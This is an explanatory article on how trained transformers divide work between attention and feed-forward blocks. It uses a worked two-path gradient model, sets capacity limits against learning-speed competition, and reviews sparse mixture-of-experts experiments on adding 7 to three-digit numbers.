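# Whether trained networks reallocate computation among redundant components: gradient dynamics versus capacity limits

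## The question, the network parts involved and the two explanations

In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to add 7 to a three-digit number, then switched off one block of each network, the feed-forward network (FFN). Networks trained with an ordinary FFN still got 11.9% of the output digits right, while those trained with a sparse FFN, in which only a quarter of the block is active for any one symbol, got 44.3%.

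Both versions solved the task perfectly before the removal, so the difference comes from how training had divided the work among their parts. The sparse network had learned to do more of the addition in its other main block, attention. Similarly, when researchers make one part of a network sparse, narrow it, freeze it or remove it, another part that could do the same job often ends up doing more of it. One explanation is that the restricted part lacks the capacity for the work. The other is that the restricted part could do the work but learns it too slowly during training, so another part learns it first.

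### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single digits, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers (64 of them in the addition networks above, thousands in large language models). That vector then serves as a running total for its position in the sequence, and the name for this running total is the residual stream. Each layer of the network contains two blocks. Each block reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer as two additions:

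h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

Attention carries information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position it can access. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors and writes the result to the stream.

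The FFN (many papers say MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix of trained weights, usually producing a longer vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The full formula is FFN(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. A common choice for σ replaces negative numbers with zero. An FFN gets information about other positions only through what attention has already written into the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labor in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while FFNs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

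A final matrix turns the last state of the stream into one score for each possible output token, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the score of the correct answer is also a sum, with one share from each block. Direct logit attribution measures those shares. If the correct answer scores 10, attention may have supplied 6 and the FFN 4. The output depends only on the total, so it would be the same if attention had supplied 4 and the FFN 6.

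Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives about 0.01. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. All the blocks share this one loss, so once the answer is nearly right, little error remains to drive further change in any block, regardless of which one made it right.

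### Substitutable components and reallocation

A component is a part of a network that researchers can study or remove on its own, such as an attention head, a whole attention layer or an FFN. Two components are substitutable for a task when either could learn to do it if the other did not. Suppose the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima" appears early in a text and the question "What is the capital of Peru?" appears later. An FFN could supply the answer from its weights, because the fact appeared many times in training, or an attention head could copy "Lima" from the earlier sentence, so the two are substitutable for this question. They are not substitutable for a question about the name of a character introduced three lines earlier, because an FFN cannot read other positions and no stored fact would help.

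Substitutability is about what a component could learn, so we can infer little from it about what the component does in a trained network. For example, if an FFN could have learned the capital of Peru but never had to because an attention head supplied it, removing that head will not make the FFN produce the answer.

Reallocation means that training changes which component does a given piece of work. Identifying it requires a reference, either a comparison model with the same task and a different design, or the same network at an earlier stage of training. "Attention supplies 60% of the correct score" describes a division of work, and is evidence of reallocation only when compared with a second figure, such as 40% in a network with an ordinary FFN. When the reference is a separate model, saying that work "moved" is shorthand, because the sparse network never did that work in its FFN. The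 choice of reference also affects the answer. For one of their sparse designs, Smithline and Mascioli found a much smaller shift after widening the sparse FFN so that as much of it was active per token as in the ordinary one.

### Ablating, freezing and clamping

Four interventions recur in this research, and a toy network with two parts is enough to show how they differ. Parts A and B multiply the same input number x by trained weights a and b, respectively, and the network outputs the sum. The correct output is 10x, so any two weights that add up to 10 are a perfect solution. Suppose training ends at a = 7 and b = 3.

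*Ablation after training* replaces A's output in the finished network with zero, with A's average output, or with A's output on some other input. Setting it to zero leaves 3x, so for x = 1 the network outputs 3 instead of the correct 10. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, A's average output is 14, and using it for x = 1 makes the network output 17. Using A's output for x = 3 makes it output 24. The effect of removing A therefore depends on what replaces its output, but all three versions measure how much the finished network relies on A.

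*Ablation throughout training* removes A before the first training step. B then has to learn everything and reaches b = 10, and the network makes no mistakes. The two procedures give opposite impressions of how much A matters, but both are called ablation. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, notes that interpretability researchers usually mean the first procedure, while ablation tables in papers on network architecture usually report the second, which Tian prefers to call retraining.

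*Freezing* keeps A at its random starting weight, say a = 2, and trains only B, which settles at b = 8. A still passes on a signal that varies with the input, and B learns to build on it. When the network succeeds, the frozen component has therefore contributed something even though it learned nothing, so freezing is a gentler test than ablation throughout training.

*Clamping* fixes chosen internal activations, the numbers that flow through the network, while the rest of the network learns. An experimenter might overwrite A's output with 9x from the first step, as if A had already learned nearly everything, and watch what B does with the small remainder. Freezing keeps a component's starting weights, whereas clamping lets the experimenter choose the activations. Ablation throughout training is clamping to zero. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction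 head?*, developed the method to study attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it. They based it on optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to control chosen neurons with light.

### What "capacity" means

A hard capacity limit is one that training cannot remove, because no setting of the weights solves the task. For example, suppose a component consists of 50 on/off switches and has to store 100 labels, each decided by a coin flip. The switches have 2⁵⁰ settings, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of labels, so nearly every list has no setting that stores it.

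Reduced capacity is a weaker condition. A component with 200 switches has less capacity than one with 1,000, but either could store the 100 labels. The smaller one may take longer to reach a setting that works, or may depend more on a favorable starting point.

One successful training run rules out a hard capacity limit for that task and network size. A failed run is much weaker evidence for a limit, because training can miss solutions that exist. A standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the gap between what transformers can express and what they can learn, and proves that a randomly initialized transformer cannot learn parity once the strings are long enough.

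Papers use "capacity" for several of these things, which causes some of their disagreements. Smithline and Mascioli mean the number of hidden units available to one token, so they can write without contradiction that their effect is not "a strict capacity limitation" and that reduced capacity per token accounts for about a third of it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses "expressivity" for what an architecture can represent at all and "capacity" for what networks of a given depth and width achieve in practice, which is partly an empirical matter. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), Nguyen and Reddy call a network capacity-constrained if it never fully memorizes its training data, however long it trains. They point out that a network with room to spare could meet that condition if its data contain so many rare items that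 it never finishes learning them. When one abstract attributes an effect to capacity and another denies that capacity is the cause, a reader has to check which meaning each uses before concluding that the results conflict.

In what follows, the capacity explanation means the version with a hard limit.

### The two explanations

The capacity explanation is based on limits to what a component can represent or store. A narrow FFN can compute only some functions and hold only so many facts. If the task requires more, the loss stays high as long as the network depends on that FFN, and only another component can reduce it. The order in which components learn then matters little. The computation moves elsewhere even with different initial weights, a different learning rate or ten times more training, because no solution keeps it in the narrow FFN. The explanation is attractive partly because it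 doesn't require a theory of training. It also predicts where the shift should begin, which is the FFN size at which the computation no longer fits.

The training-dynamics explanation attributes the division of work to differences in how fast components learn from a shared loss. Suppose attention and the FFN could each do the whole job. Gradient descent updates both to reduce the error that remains after the network sums their contributions. If attention learns faster, it removes most of that error early, so the FFN's updates shrink before it has learned much and it remains a minor contributor, even though it is large enough to do more. In Nguyen and Reddy's formulation, how fast one sub-circuit improves depends on how much of the loss the others already explain. Singh and colleagues suggest, metaphorically, that attention heads may be "racing to minimize the loss". On this view, a restriction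 such as sparsity matters because it slows a component's learning, and the division of work should change if an experimenter alters the learning speeds or gives one component a head start, without changing any component's size. Smithline and Mascioli lean towards this explanation for their sparse FFNs, but they only "conjecture" that gradient descent does the reallocating.

Both explanations can hold in one network. For example, an FFN may be slow to store a thousand labels and unable to store a million. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, report both effects in a two-layer transformer. As the training data become more varied, the network's behavior changes at two thresholds. They attribute the lower one to competing learning speeds and the higher one to a limit on what the network can represent. Nguyen and Reddy's own model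 supports the learning-speed explanation, but they leave room for capacity limits in other settings.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations, often in the hope of making AI systems safer, and ablation is one of their main tools. But an ablation result from one network may not apply to others trained on the same task. The sparse network in the opening example keeps nearly half of its accuracy without the FFN, so it relies largely on attention to add 7, while an ordinary network with the same training relies on attention far less. Barez and colleagues make the related point that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not whether the model gained the ability because the head formed.

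Self-repair can also hide a component's importance in a trained network, without any further training. When an earlier component is removed, later components change their output within the same pass through the network. Reallocation, by contrast, takes place over many training steps. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), by Gong, Lu and colleagues, presents a method for finding the backups involved in self-repair, which become important only after the primary components are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can both underestimate a component's importance and misattribute what it did. The accuracy measured after a single ablation may reflect self-repair, reallocation or plain redundancy. Singh and colleagues warn that removing one part at a time can miss redundancy.

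The second worry concerns networks that researchers alter to make them easier to interpret. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the nonlinear function in the FFN with one that makes neurons suppress each other, so that more neurons would respond to a single recognizable concept. More neurons did, but according to the survey by Barez and colleagues, many other features remained packed together in the suppressed neurons at low strength, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again. Barez and colleagues call this "smuggling" and take it as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one block. Similarly, someone who explained every unit in the sparse FFN would still miss the part of the addition that attention does.

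The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the readable block lacks capacity, enlarging it should return the computation to it. If it only learns too slowly, a higher learning rate or an earlier start to its training might do so at the same size. Enlarging the block is a poor way to tell the two explanations apart, because a wider block may also learn faster.

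## Two interchangeable paths under gradient descent: a worked model

The toy network used above to define ablation and freezing gave each part a single weight. Giving each part two weights in a row makes it slightly more like an FFN, which has two weight matrices, and makes the two parts compete. The model can still be solved by hand.

Let the input and the correct output both be 1. Path p multiplies the input by two weights, both equal to a, and adds p = a² to the output. Path q does the same with two weights equal to b and adds q = b². The network outputs p + q, its error is r = 1 − p − q, and the loss is half the squared error. Either path could produce the correct output alone, so any uneven split between them has to come from training.

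### How a shared error turns speed into a share

Nudging one of path p's weights changes the output by a times the nudge, because the other weight multiplies it. The loss therefore slopes downhill at a·r in that direction, and gradient descent moves the weight at a speed of (rate of p)·a·r, where the rate is the learning rate for that path. The other weight in the path moves at the same speed, so the two stay equal. Their product p then changes by a times that speed for each of the two weights, and a·a is p again:

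dp/dt = 2 · (rate of p) · p · r

dq/dt = 2 · (rate of q) · q · r

These equations treat the training steps as infinitely small, an idealization called gradient flow.

Both equations contain the same error r, so any error one path corrects also disappears from the other's equation. Each path also grows in proportion to its current size. With equal rates, both paths therefore grow by the same percentage at every moment, and the ratio p/q never changes. If p starts at 0.01 and q at 0.03, they end at 0.25 and 0.75. This three-to-one split comes from the random starting weights, not the task, and training preserves it as both paths grow.

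If both paths start at 0.01 and p learns at half the rate of q, then q quadruples whenever p doubles. When p reaches 0.02, q is at 0.04; when p reaches 0.04, q is at 0.16; and when p reaches 0.08, q is at 0.64 and the error has shrunk to 0.28, which is too small for p to double again. Since q = 100p² throughout, and the two must add up to 1, training ends with p at about 0.095 and q at about 0.905. The slower path contributes less than a tenth of the total, although it could have produced all of it.

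The smaller the starting values, the more lopsided the result. When both paths start at 0.001, the half-speed path ends at 0.031, because the faster path has more doublings in which to pull ahead. When both start at 0.4, the half-speed path ends at 0.46, because the network already has most of the answer and little left to learn.

If p is frozen at 0.01 instead of slowed, q reaches 0.99. If q is frozen at 0.01, p reaches 0.99 even at half speed, but takes about twice as long.

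### Adding a hard limit

Suppose instead that path p has a hard capacity limit, so its weights cannot grow past the point where p = 0.2. If both paths start equal and learn at the same rate, they climb together to 0.2, then p stops and q continues alone to 0.8. The finished network looks much like the one in the half-speed case, with p doing little and q doing a lot, so telling the two cases apart requires interventions. The outcomes of these interventions are below, with every run starting from 0.01.

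| Intervention | Final p and q, no cap | Final p and q, p capped at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal rates) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Double the rate of p | 0.905 and 0.095 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Halve the rate of p | 0.095 and 0.905 | 0.095 and 0.905 |
| Freeze p at 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| Freeze q at 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.2 and 0.01, error 0.79 |

To test whether p has a hard limit, we can freeze q. An uncapped p then takes over the task, while a capped p stops at 0.2 and most of the error remains, however long it trains. Changing p's learning rate tests whether the paths are competing. If they are, doubling it moves the split from 0.5 to 0.905, but if the cap is what limits p, the split doesn't change.

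The rows with identical outcomes show tests that cannot reveal whether p is capped. If p is frozen, q completes the fit with or without the cap, and if p's rate is halved, p never gets far enough to reach the cap. In the capped model, p ends at 0.2 only if its rate is at least about 68% of q's. Below that threshold, p's share depends on its speed, and above it, on the cap. An experimenter who only slows p could therefore see its share fall and conclude that competition explains everything, even when p is capped. Speeding p up is more informative because it shows whether p's share keeps rising or reaches a ceiling.

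If a freezing experiment ends too early, a slow component will look like a limited one. Suppose we measure time so that the ordinary learning rate is 1, freeze q at 0.01, and let p learn at half speed without a cap. After 3 units of time, p is about 0.16, which looks much like a cap near 0.2. It passes 0.98 only after about 9.3 units.

### What the published theory proves

This model descends from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which gave exact solutions for the training of deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear function between them. These networks can compute only what a single matrix could, but their training still shows long plateaus followed by sudden drops in loss. The method breaks the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Under suitable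 starting conditions, each pattern trains separately, like a copy of the model above with its own target in place of 1.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extend this to networks with many routes from input to output. They add gates that switch parts of a linear network on or off for each input, which lets the network compute nonlinear functions. In their equations, the error that trains a path is its target minus the summed contributions of all paths that end at the same output, which generalizes r. The reduction to one small equation per pattern is exact if the gates are given in advance, the same patterns describe the data for every path, and the weights start out aligned with those patterns. Simulations from small random weights stay close to the predicted curves.

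In this theory, a path learns faster when its inputs predict its outputs more strongly. A weight matrix learns faster when more paths run through it, because it receives a gradient from each. A path that is active for only a fraction of the data learns more slowly, because its correlations are scaled down by that fraction.

Saxe and colleagues applied this to a routing task, in which a network receives an input in one of several places and has to send the answer to one of several others. The network could give each combination its own path or run them all through a shared hidden layer. Both designs reach zero training error, but the shared one learns faster, and they conclude that it will dominate when both exist in one network. This conclusion goes beyond the exact reduction, which compares networks with different degrees of sharing. It rests on the difference in learning speed and on simulations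 in which networks learned to handle untrained combinations, reliably once training covered about 40% of all combinations. The same threshold appeared with altered versions of two standard image datasets. As in the worked model, the effect depends on small initial weights. With large ones, the network fits its training data but fails on untrained combinations.

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, come closest to the two-path setting. Their network has parallel chains of matrices that feed one output and train on one loss. For very wide layers, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a small learning rate, they derive a set of coupled equations for each pattern, one per pathway. If the layers were infinitely wide, all pathways would start identical and contribute equally to the output. At finite width, small random differences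 between the pathways remain, and depth amplifies them.

The worked model reproduces the amplification. With the same starts of 0.01 and 0.03 and equal rates, the final split depends on the number of weights per path. With one weight each, both paths gain the same absolute amount and end at 0.49 and 0.51. With two weights each, they keep their initial ratio and end at 0.25 and 0.75. With three weights each, a path's growth rate increases more than proportionally with its size, and they end at 0.07 and 0.93.

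Shi and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained networks with two pathways of 1,000 units per layer. At depth 2, the pathways shared each pattern roughly evenly. At depths 3 and 4 the split was already uneven, and by depth 7 each of the strongest patterns was almost entirely in one pathway. The assignment of patterns to pathways depended on the random starting weights. Networks using either of two common nonlinear functions, ReLU or Tanh, also followed the trend, though the proof does not cover them.

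Their even split at depth 2 differs from the 0.25 and 0.75 above because the starting weights differ. In the coordinates Shi and colleagues use, a pathway's earlier matrices start at full size and only the last starts near zero. If each path in the worked model likewise starts with one weight near 1 and the other near 0, the same initial contributions of 0.01 and 0.03 end at 0.49 and 0.51. The large weight gives the small one a strong gradient from the start, so an early lead barely grows. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) studies two pathways of one neuron each and finds that whether one finishes learning before the other has properly begun depends on how unequal the weights within each pathway are at the start.

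Temporarily freezing one path in the worked model can permanently change the outcome. Suppose q is frozen at 0.01 until p reaches 0.5 and is then released. The paths now grow at the same proportional rate from a ratio of 50 to 1, so they end at 0.98 and 0.02. The same freeze has no effect if it starts after the error has reached zero.

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained a network with two four-layer pathways and froze one pathway for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). When the freeze began at the start of training, every pattern ended up in the other pathway. A freeze that began at epoch 400 affected only the patterns the network had yet to learn, and one that began at epoch 750 made almost no difference.

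Another of their experiments combines both explanations in one network. They froze pathway B for the first 200 epochs and blocked pathway A from carrying the second-strongest pattern throughout training, which limited A's capacity for that pattern alone. Once released, B learned only the blocked pattern. It could have learned the others, but A had already removed the error that would have trained it. Capacity therefore explains why B learned the blocked pattern, and timing explains why the others ended up in A. The experiment imitates a study of kittens in which researchers closed one eye early in life and damaged part of the other. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field affected by the damage.

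### Adam makes the race less lopsided

People usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients. Sign gradient descent is an idealized version of Adam in which every weight moves by a fixed step in the direction that reduces the error, whatever the size of its gradient.

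Under fixed steps, the weights grow by a constant amount per step instead of a constant percentage. Both paths start at 0.01, so every weight starts at 0.1. If p's weights grow at half the speed of q's, they gain 0.387 while q's gain 0.774. At that point a is 0.487, b is 0.874, and their squares add up to 1. Path p ends near 0.24, compared with 0.095 under gradient descent.

The gap between gradient descent and fixed steps widens as the starting weights shrink. From starts of 0.0001, the half-speed path ends at 0.01 under gradient descent and 0.204 under fixed steps. Head starts also matter less under fixed steps. Starts of 0.01 and 0.03 lead to 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 and 0.75 under gradient descent.

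In the gradient descent equations above, halving a path's learning rate has the same effect as halving its gradient. Under fixed steps, halving the learning rate still slows the path, but halving the gradient has no effect because only the gradient's sign matters. A component that lags because its gradients are weak would therefore catch up under an idealized Adam. An experimenter who tried to slow a component by scaling down its gradients could also see no shift and wrongly rule out competition.

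*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) finds that Adam's updates differ greatly from those of a more elaborate method that accounts for curvature, and suggests that sign gradient descent may be a better model of Adam. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) analyzes deep linear networks in which each pattern trains separately. With two or more layers, the time a pattern needs to emerge under gradient descent grows without bound as its starting value shrinks, whereas under sign gradient descent it stays finite.

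They also show where the idealization should fail. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator of its update. Their simplified Adam, which keeps no memory of past gradients, behaves like sign gradient descent when a gradient is much larger than ε, and like plain gradient descent at a rescaled speed when it is much smaller. A path with extremely weak gradients could therefore lose the race as it would under plain gradient descent. They don't offer the result as a theorem about the real algorithm.

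Other optimizers alter the race between the paths more. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent on a deep linear network learns the strongest patterns first. Muon equalizes the size of a matrix's update across directions, and an idealized form of it learns all the patterns at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first. In a nonlinear example from *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), gradient descent produces a straight decision boundary, while Adam without momentum produces a bent one that is closer to optimal on the same classification task. Neither result is about how components divide the work, but both make it risky to assume that a split measured with one optimizer holds under another.

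### Weight decay and large steps

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty can keep shifting contribution from one path to another after the error is nearly gone. If a path multiplies L equal weights to contribute p, each weight is p^(1/L) and the sum of their squares is L·p^(2/L).

With one layer, the weight-decay penalty on a path is p². An even split has a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a single path has a penalty of 1, so decay pushes towards an even split. With two layers, the penalty on a path is 2p, and the total is 2 however the work is divided. With three layers, the total is about 3.78 for an even split and 3 for a single path, so decay pushes towards one path.

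At two layers, the penalties on the two paths stop being equal if one path's input is weaker. Suppose path p receives an input signal half as strong, so the product of its weights must double to make the same contribution. Its penalty becomes 4p, against 2q for the other path, and weight decay gradually shifts the whole contribution to q. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) describes the general version: for two-layer units, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty similar to the lasso, which drives the less useful terms of a statistical model to exactly zero.

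Decay also complicates the learning-rate test. If halving p's learning rate also halves its decay, the two-layer race ends almost as before, with the total slightly short of 1. If only the gradient is halved, the remaining error is too small for p's gradient to offset its decay, and p vanishes given enough training. With a decay strength of 0.01, p halves about every 69 units of time, so most of its decline comes long after the race ends at around 5.

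Large training steps instead favor dividing a pattern between the two paths. Gradient descent is known to be unable to settle at a solution whose sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around it, exceeds 2 divided by the step size. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that when paths have more than two layers, the pattern is entirely in one path at the sharpest solutions and divided equally at the flattest. For paths with L layers that contribute p and q to the pattern, the sharpness is L·(p^(2−2/L) + q^(2−2/L)). With three layers and a target of 1, the sharpness is 3 for a single path and about 2.38 for an even split, so a step size above 0.67 makes the single-path solution unstable, while the even split remains stable up to 0.84.

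In their simulations, training with large steps began with the usual race, in which one path took most of the signal. Then the error began to oscillate, and the oscillations moved signal back to the other path until the solution was flat enough. They observed the same reversal in a small Tanh network and between paths of different depths, where small steps favor the shallower path. This seriously qualifies the racing theory, which assumes infinitely small steps. Raising the learning rate of a whole network is therefore a poor test for competition, because instability alone may change the split. The test has to change one path's learning rate relative to the other's.

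With two layers the sharpness is 2(p + q), whatever the split, so none of this appears in the worked model.

### What the model leaves out

The model uses squared error, whereas language models use a negative log loss. Much of the argument still holds with that loss. If the loss depends only on the sum p + q, both paths still share one error signal, and halving the rate of p still gives q = 100p². But the negative log loss keeps falling as the correct answer's score grows, so the total has no fixed target. The half-speed path supplies 9.5% of the score at a total of 1 but would supply 3.1% at a total of 10, so a share measured at one checkpoint may not last.

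Real training also uses small random batches of data, which adds noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that deep linear networks still learn the patterns in stages, strongest first, but take longer.

The larger omissions concern the components. The two paths here differ only in their speed and their cap, whereas an attention head and an FFN compute different kinds of function, and each may be able to do only part of the other's work. Their speeds also change during training. Part of the difficulty is that nonlinear functions determine which units are active on which inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the gated theory to some ReLU networks, but Kim and Lee list attention heads and mixtures of experts (FFNs split into several smaller networks, with a router that picks a few for each token) as future work. For transformers,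 the race is so far mostly an interpretation of experiments, as in the racing metaphor of Singh and colleagues or in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which tracks which of three competing circuits wins in each of 12 training runs.

The two paths in the model run in parallel, but in a transformer the FFN's input includes the output of the attention layer before it. Attention can therefore give the FFN better inputs to learn from while also reducing the error that trains it. The model includes only the reduction in error, so it will tend to overstate how much one component's progress slows the other's learning.

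## Sparse feed-forward experts in a one-layer transformer

Smithline and Mascioli's addition networks replace the two paths in the worked model with real blocks, attention and an FFN. Each network has only one layer, so its attention block has to do any of the work that training leaves out of the FFN.

### Adding 7, one digit at a time

The networks read and write digits backwards, ones first, the order in which people add on paper. For 593 + 7, a network reads 3, 9, 5 and an end marker, and should write 0, 0, 6, 0 and another end marker. The ones digit is 3 + 7 = 10, so the network must write 0 and carry 1. The tens digit is 9 + 1 = 10, which again gives 0 and a carry. The hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The fourth digit is 1 only when the sum reaches 1,000, so here it is 0.

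Every output digit comes from one of three operations: add 7, add 1, or leave the digit alone. Over the 1,000 possible inputs, from 000 to 999, the network writes 4,000 digits, of which 1,000 require adding 7, 777 require adding a carried 1, and 2,223 require no change. A network that copied the input and wrote 0 in the thousands place would therefore get 55.6% of the digits right without adding anything. A network that got only the thousands digit right, by always writing 0 there, would score about 25%.

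Attention and the FFN can substitute for each other on only part of this task. The tens digit of the answer depends on the tens digit of the input and on whether the ones digit was at least 3. Only attention can fetch that information. An FFN can combine it, for example by turning "9 with a carry" into 0, but attention can do some of the combining too, because the weight a head gives to each position depends on the digits there.

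### Two blocks with nearly the same number of weights

All the networks have four attention heads and use stream vectors of 64 numbers. The dense FFN has 256 hidden units and uses all of them for every token. The sparse FFN is a mixture of experts (MoE) with four experts of 64 hidden units each. Its router, a small matrix of trained weights, sends each token to a single expert.

The dense FFN has two 64-by-256 matrices and 320 bias terms, for a total of 33,088 parameters. The MoE block has 33,536, about 1% more, because of the router and some extra bias terms. However, each token in the MoE network uses only a quarter as many hidden units. Builders of large MoE models usually keep the computation per token at the level of a dense model and let the total number of parameters grow. Smithline and Mascioli instead kept the total fixed and reduced the width per token because they wanted to study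 the bottleneck.

They trained each design from five sets of random starting weights ("seeds"), for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 examples. They used the AdamW optimizer with weight decay set to zero on this task, so the slow drift between paths that weight decay causes in the worked model does not occur here. An extra loss term pushed the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. The main runs leave out the rescaling steps that language models apply to the stream. With rescaling, the networks behave in the same way, but the differences between designs are smaller.

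### Accuracy without the FFN

Smithline and Mascioli found that, with the FFN's output set to zero, the dense networks averaged 11.9% accuracy over the five seeds (standard deviation 3.6 points) and the MoE networks averaged 44.3% (standard deviation 12.5 points).

The 32-point gap is large, but 44.3% is less than the 55.6% that copying could achieve, so the accuracy alone does not establish that attention is adding. However, the MoE networks keep their advantage at every carry length, including sums like 993 + 7, where every digit changes and copying scores nothing, so at least some of what attention does must be arithmetic.

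The opposite ablation counts against the idea that sparse networks simply tolerate damage better. With attention's output set to zero and the FFN left in place, the dense networks got 32.3% of digits right and the MoE networks only 16.8%. Compared with the dense networks, the MoE networks do better without their FFN and worse without their attention, as expected if the division of work between the two components had changed.

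Direct logit attribution is consistent with the ablations. Attention supplies about 60% of the correct digit's score in the MoE networks and about 40% in the dense ones. The MoE networks also concentrate more of the attention contribution in a single head. At the tens and hundreds places, their largest head accounts for 63% of that contribution, while the dense network's four heads contribute almost equally, with the largest at 29%.

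The results of a further test, activation patching, are harder to reconcile with the idea that the dense FFN does the computation and attention only assists. The experimenter picks two inputs that need different operations at the same place, such as 122 and 123 at the tens place, where only 123 + 7 receives a carry. They run the network on both, then rerun it on one input with the output of either attention or the FFN taken from the other input's run, and check whether the predicted digit changes. At the tens place of the dense network, swapping attention's output changes about half of the predictions and swapping the FFN's changes only about a tenth, although the FFN supplies about 60% of the correct digit's score there.

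In the dense network, attention already carries the information that decides the tens digit, and the FFN mostly increases the score. For the hundreds digit, the deciding block seems to differ between designs. Swapping the FFN's output changes more hundreds-digit predictions than swapping attention's in the dense network, but not in the MoE network.

### Four controls

Replacing the dense FFN with the MoE block gives each token fewer hidden units, divides the tokens among experts, and adds a trained router that assigns them. The controls vary these changes separately, as far as possible.

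Some of them use a gated linear unit (GLU), a common variant of the FFN. Each hidden unit in a GLU is the product of two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate. This requires a third weight matrix, so a GLU with the same number of weights has only 170 hidden units. The table gives each design's accuracy with the FFN's output set to zero.

| FFN design | Hidden units per token | Weights in the block | Accuracy without the FFN |
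|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 33,088 | 11.9% |
| Narrow dense | 64 | 8,320 | 23.7% |
| MoE, trained router | 64 | 33,536 | 44.3% |
| MoE, frozen random router | 64 | 33,536 | 49.1% |
| MoE, two experts per token | 128 | 33,536 | 18.7% |
| Dense GLU | 170 | 32,640 | 9.7% |
| MoE-GLU | 42 | 32,512 | 41.7% |
| MoE-GLU with wide experts | 170 | 130,816 | 18.3% |

The *narrow dense FFN* block is a single FFN as wide as one expert, with no router, so it isolates the effect of having fewer hidden units per token. Accuracy without the FFN rises from 11.9% to 23.7%. Narrowing alone therefore shifts some computation to attention, but less than the MoE design does.

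A frozen random router keeps its random starting weights while the rest of the network trains, which isolates the effect of the router's learning. It applies a fixed random rule to the stream vector, so identical vectors always go to the same expert and the rest of the network can adapt to the rule. Networks with frozen routers scored 49.1% without the FFN, slightly above the 44.3% for networks with trained routers. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that the shift is "driven largely by architectural sparsity rather than router-learned specialization".

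The trained routers learned to assign digits to experts partly according to which of the three operations each digit needs. The normalized mutual information between expert and operation, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, averages 0.26, against about 0.001 for random assignment. But its variation between seeds is nearly as large as that average. In one run of the GLU version, a single expert received 88% of the digits that needed the 7, and in other runs the experts overlapped. If this specialization affects how much of the computation attention does, five runs are too few to detect the effect.

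The two means have standard deviations of 9.5 and 12.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from more than 10 points in favor of trained routing to more than 20 points in favor of random routing. The reported p-value of about 0.56 means that the data show no significant difference, but they are also compatible with trained routing having an effect half as large as the full effect that Smithline and Mascioli attribute to partitioning. The control does show that the shift doesn't require a trained router, since it also appears with random routing.

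*Two experts per token.* The router now picks two of the same four experts, so each token gets 128 hidden units. Accuracy without the FFN drops to 18.7%. In MoE-GLU networks, the same change lowers it from 32.5% to 12.8%, though their experts are somewhat wider than those in the table. Smithline and Mascioli interpret this as the effect disappearing once the bottleneck is relaxed. That is slightly too strong for the plain MoE, which keeps about 7 of its 32 points. The change also loosens the partition as well as the bottleneck, since each expert sees half of the tokens instead of a quarter. A dense FFN of 128 units would be the natural comparison.

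*Wide experts.* The last control gives each expert in the MoE-GLU the full 170 units of the dense GLU. This restores the width per token and keeps the partition, but quadruples the total number of weights. Accuracy without the FFN falls from 41.7% to 18.3%, which is still above the dense GLU's 9.7%, so partitioning still has some effect, but a much smaller one.

### Dividing the gap between width and partitioning

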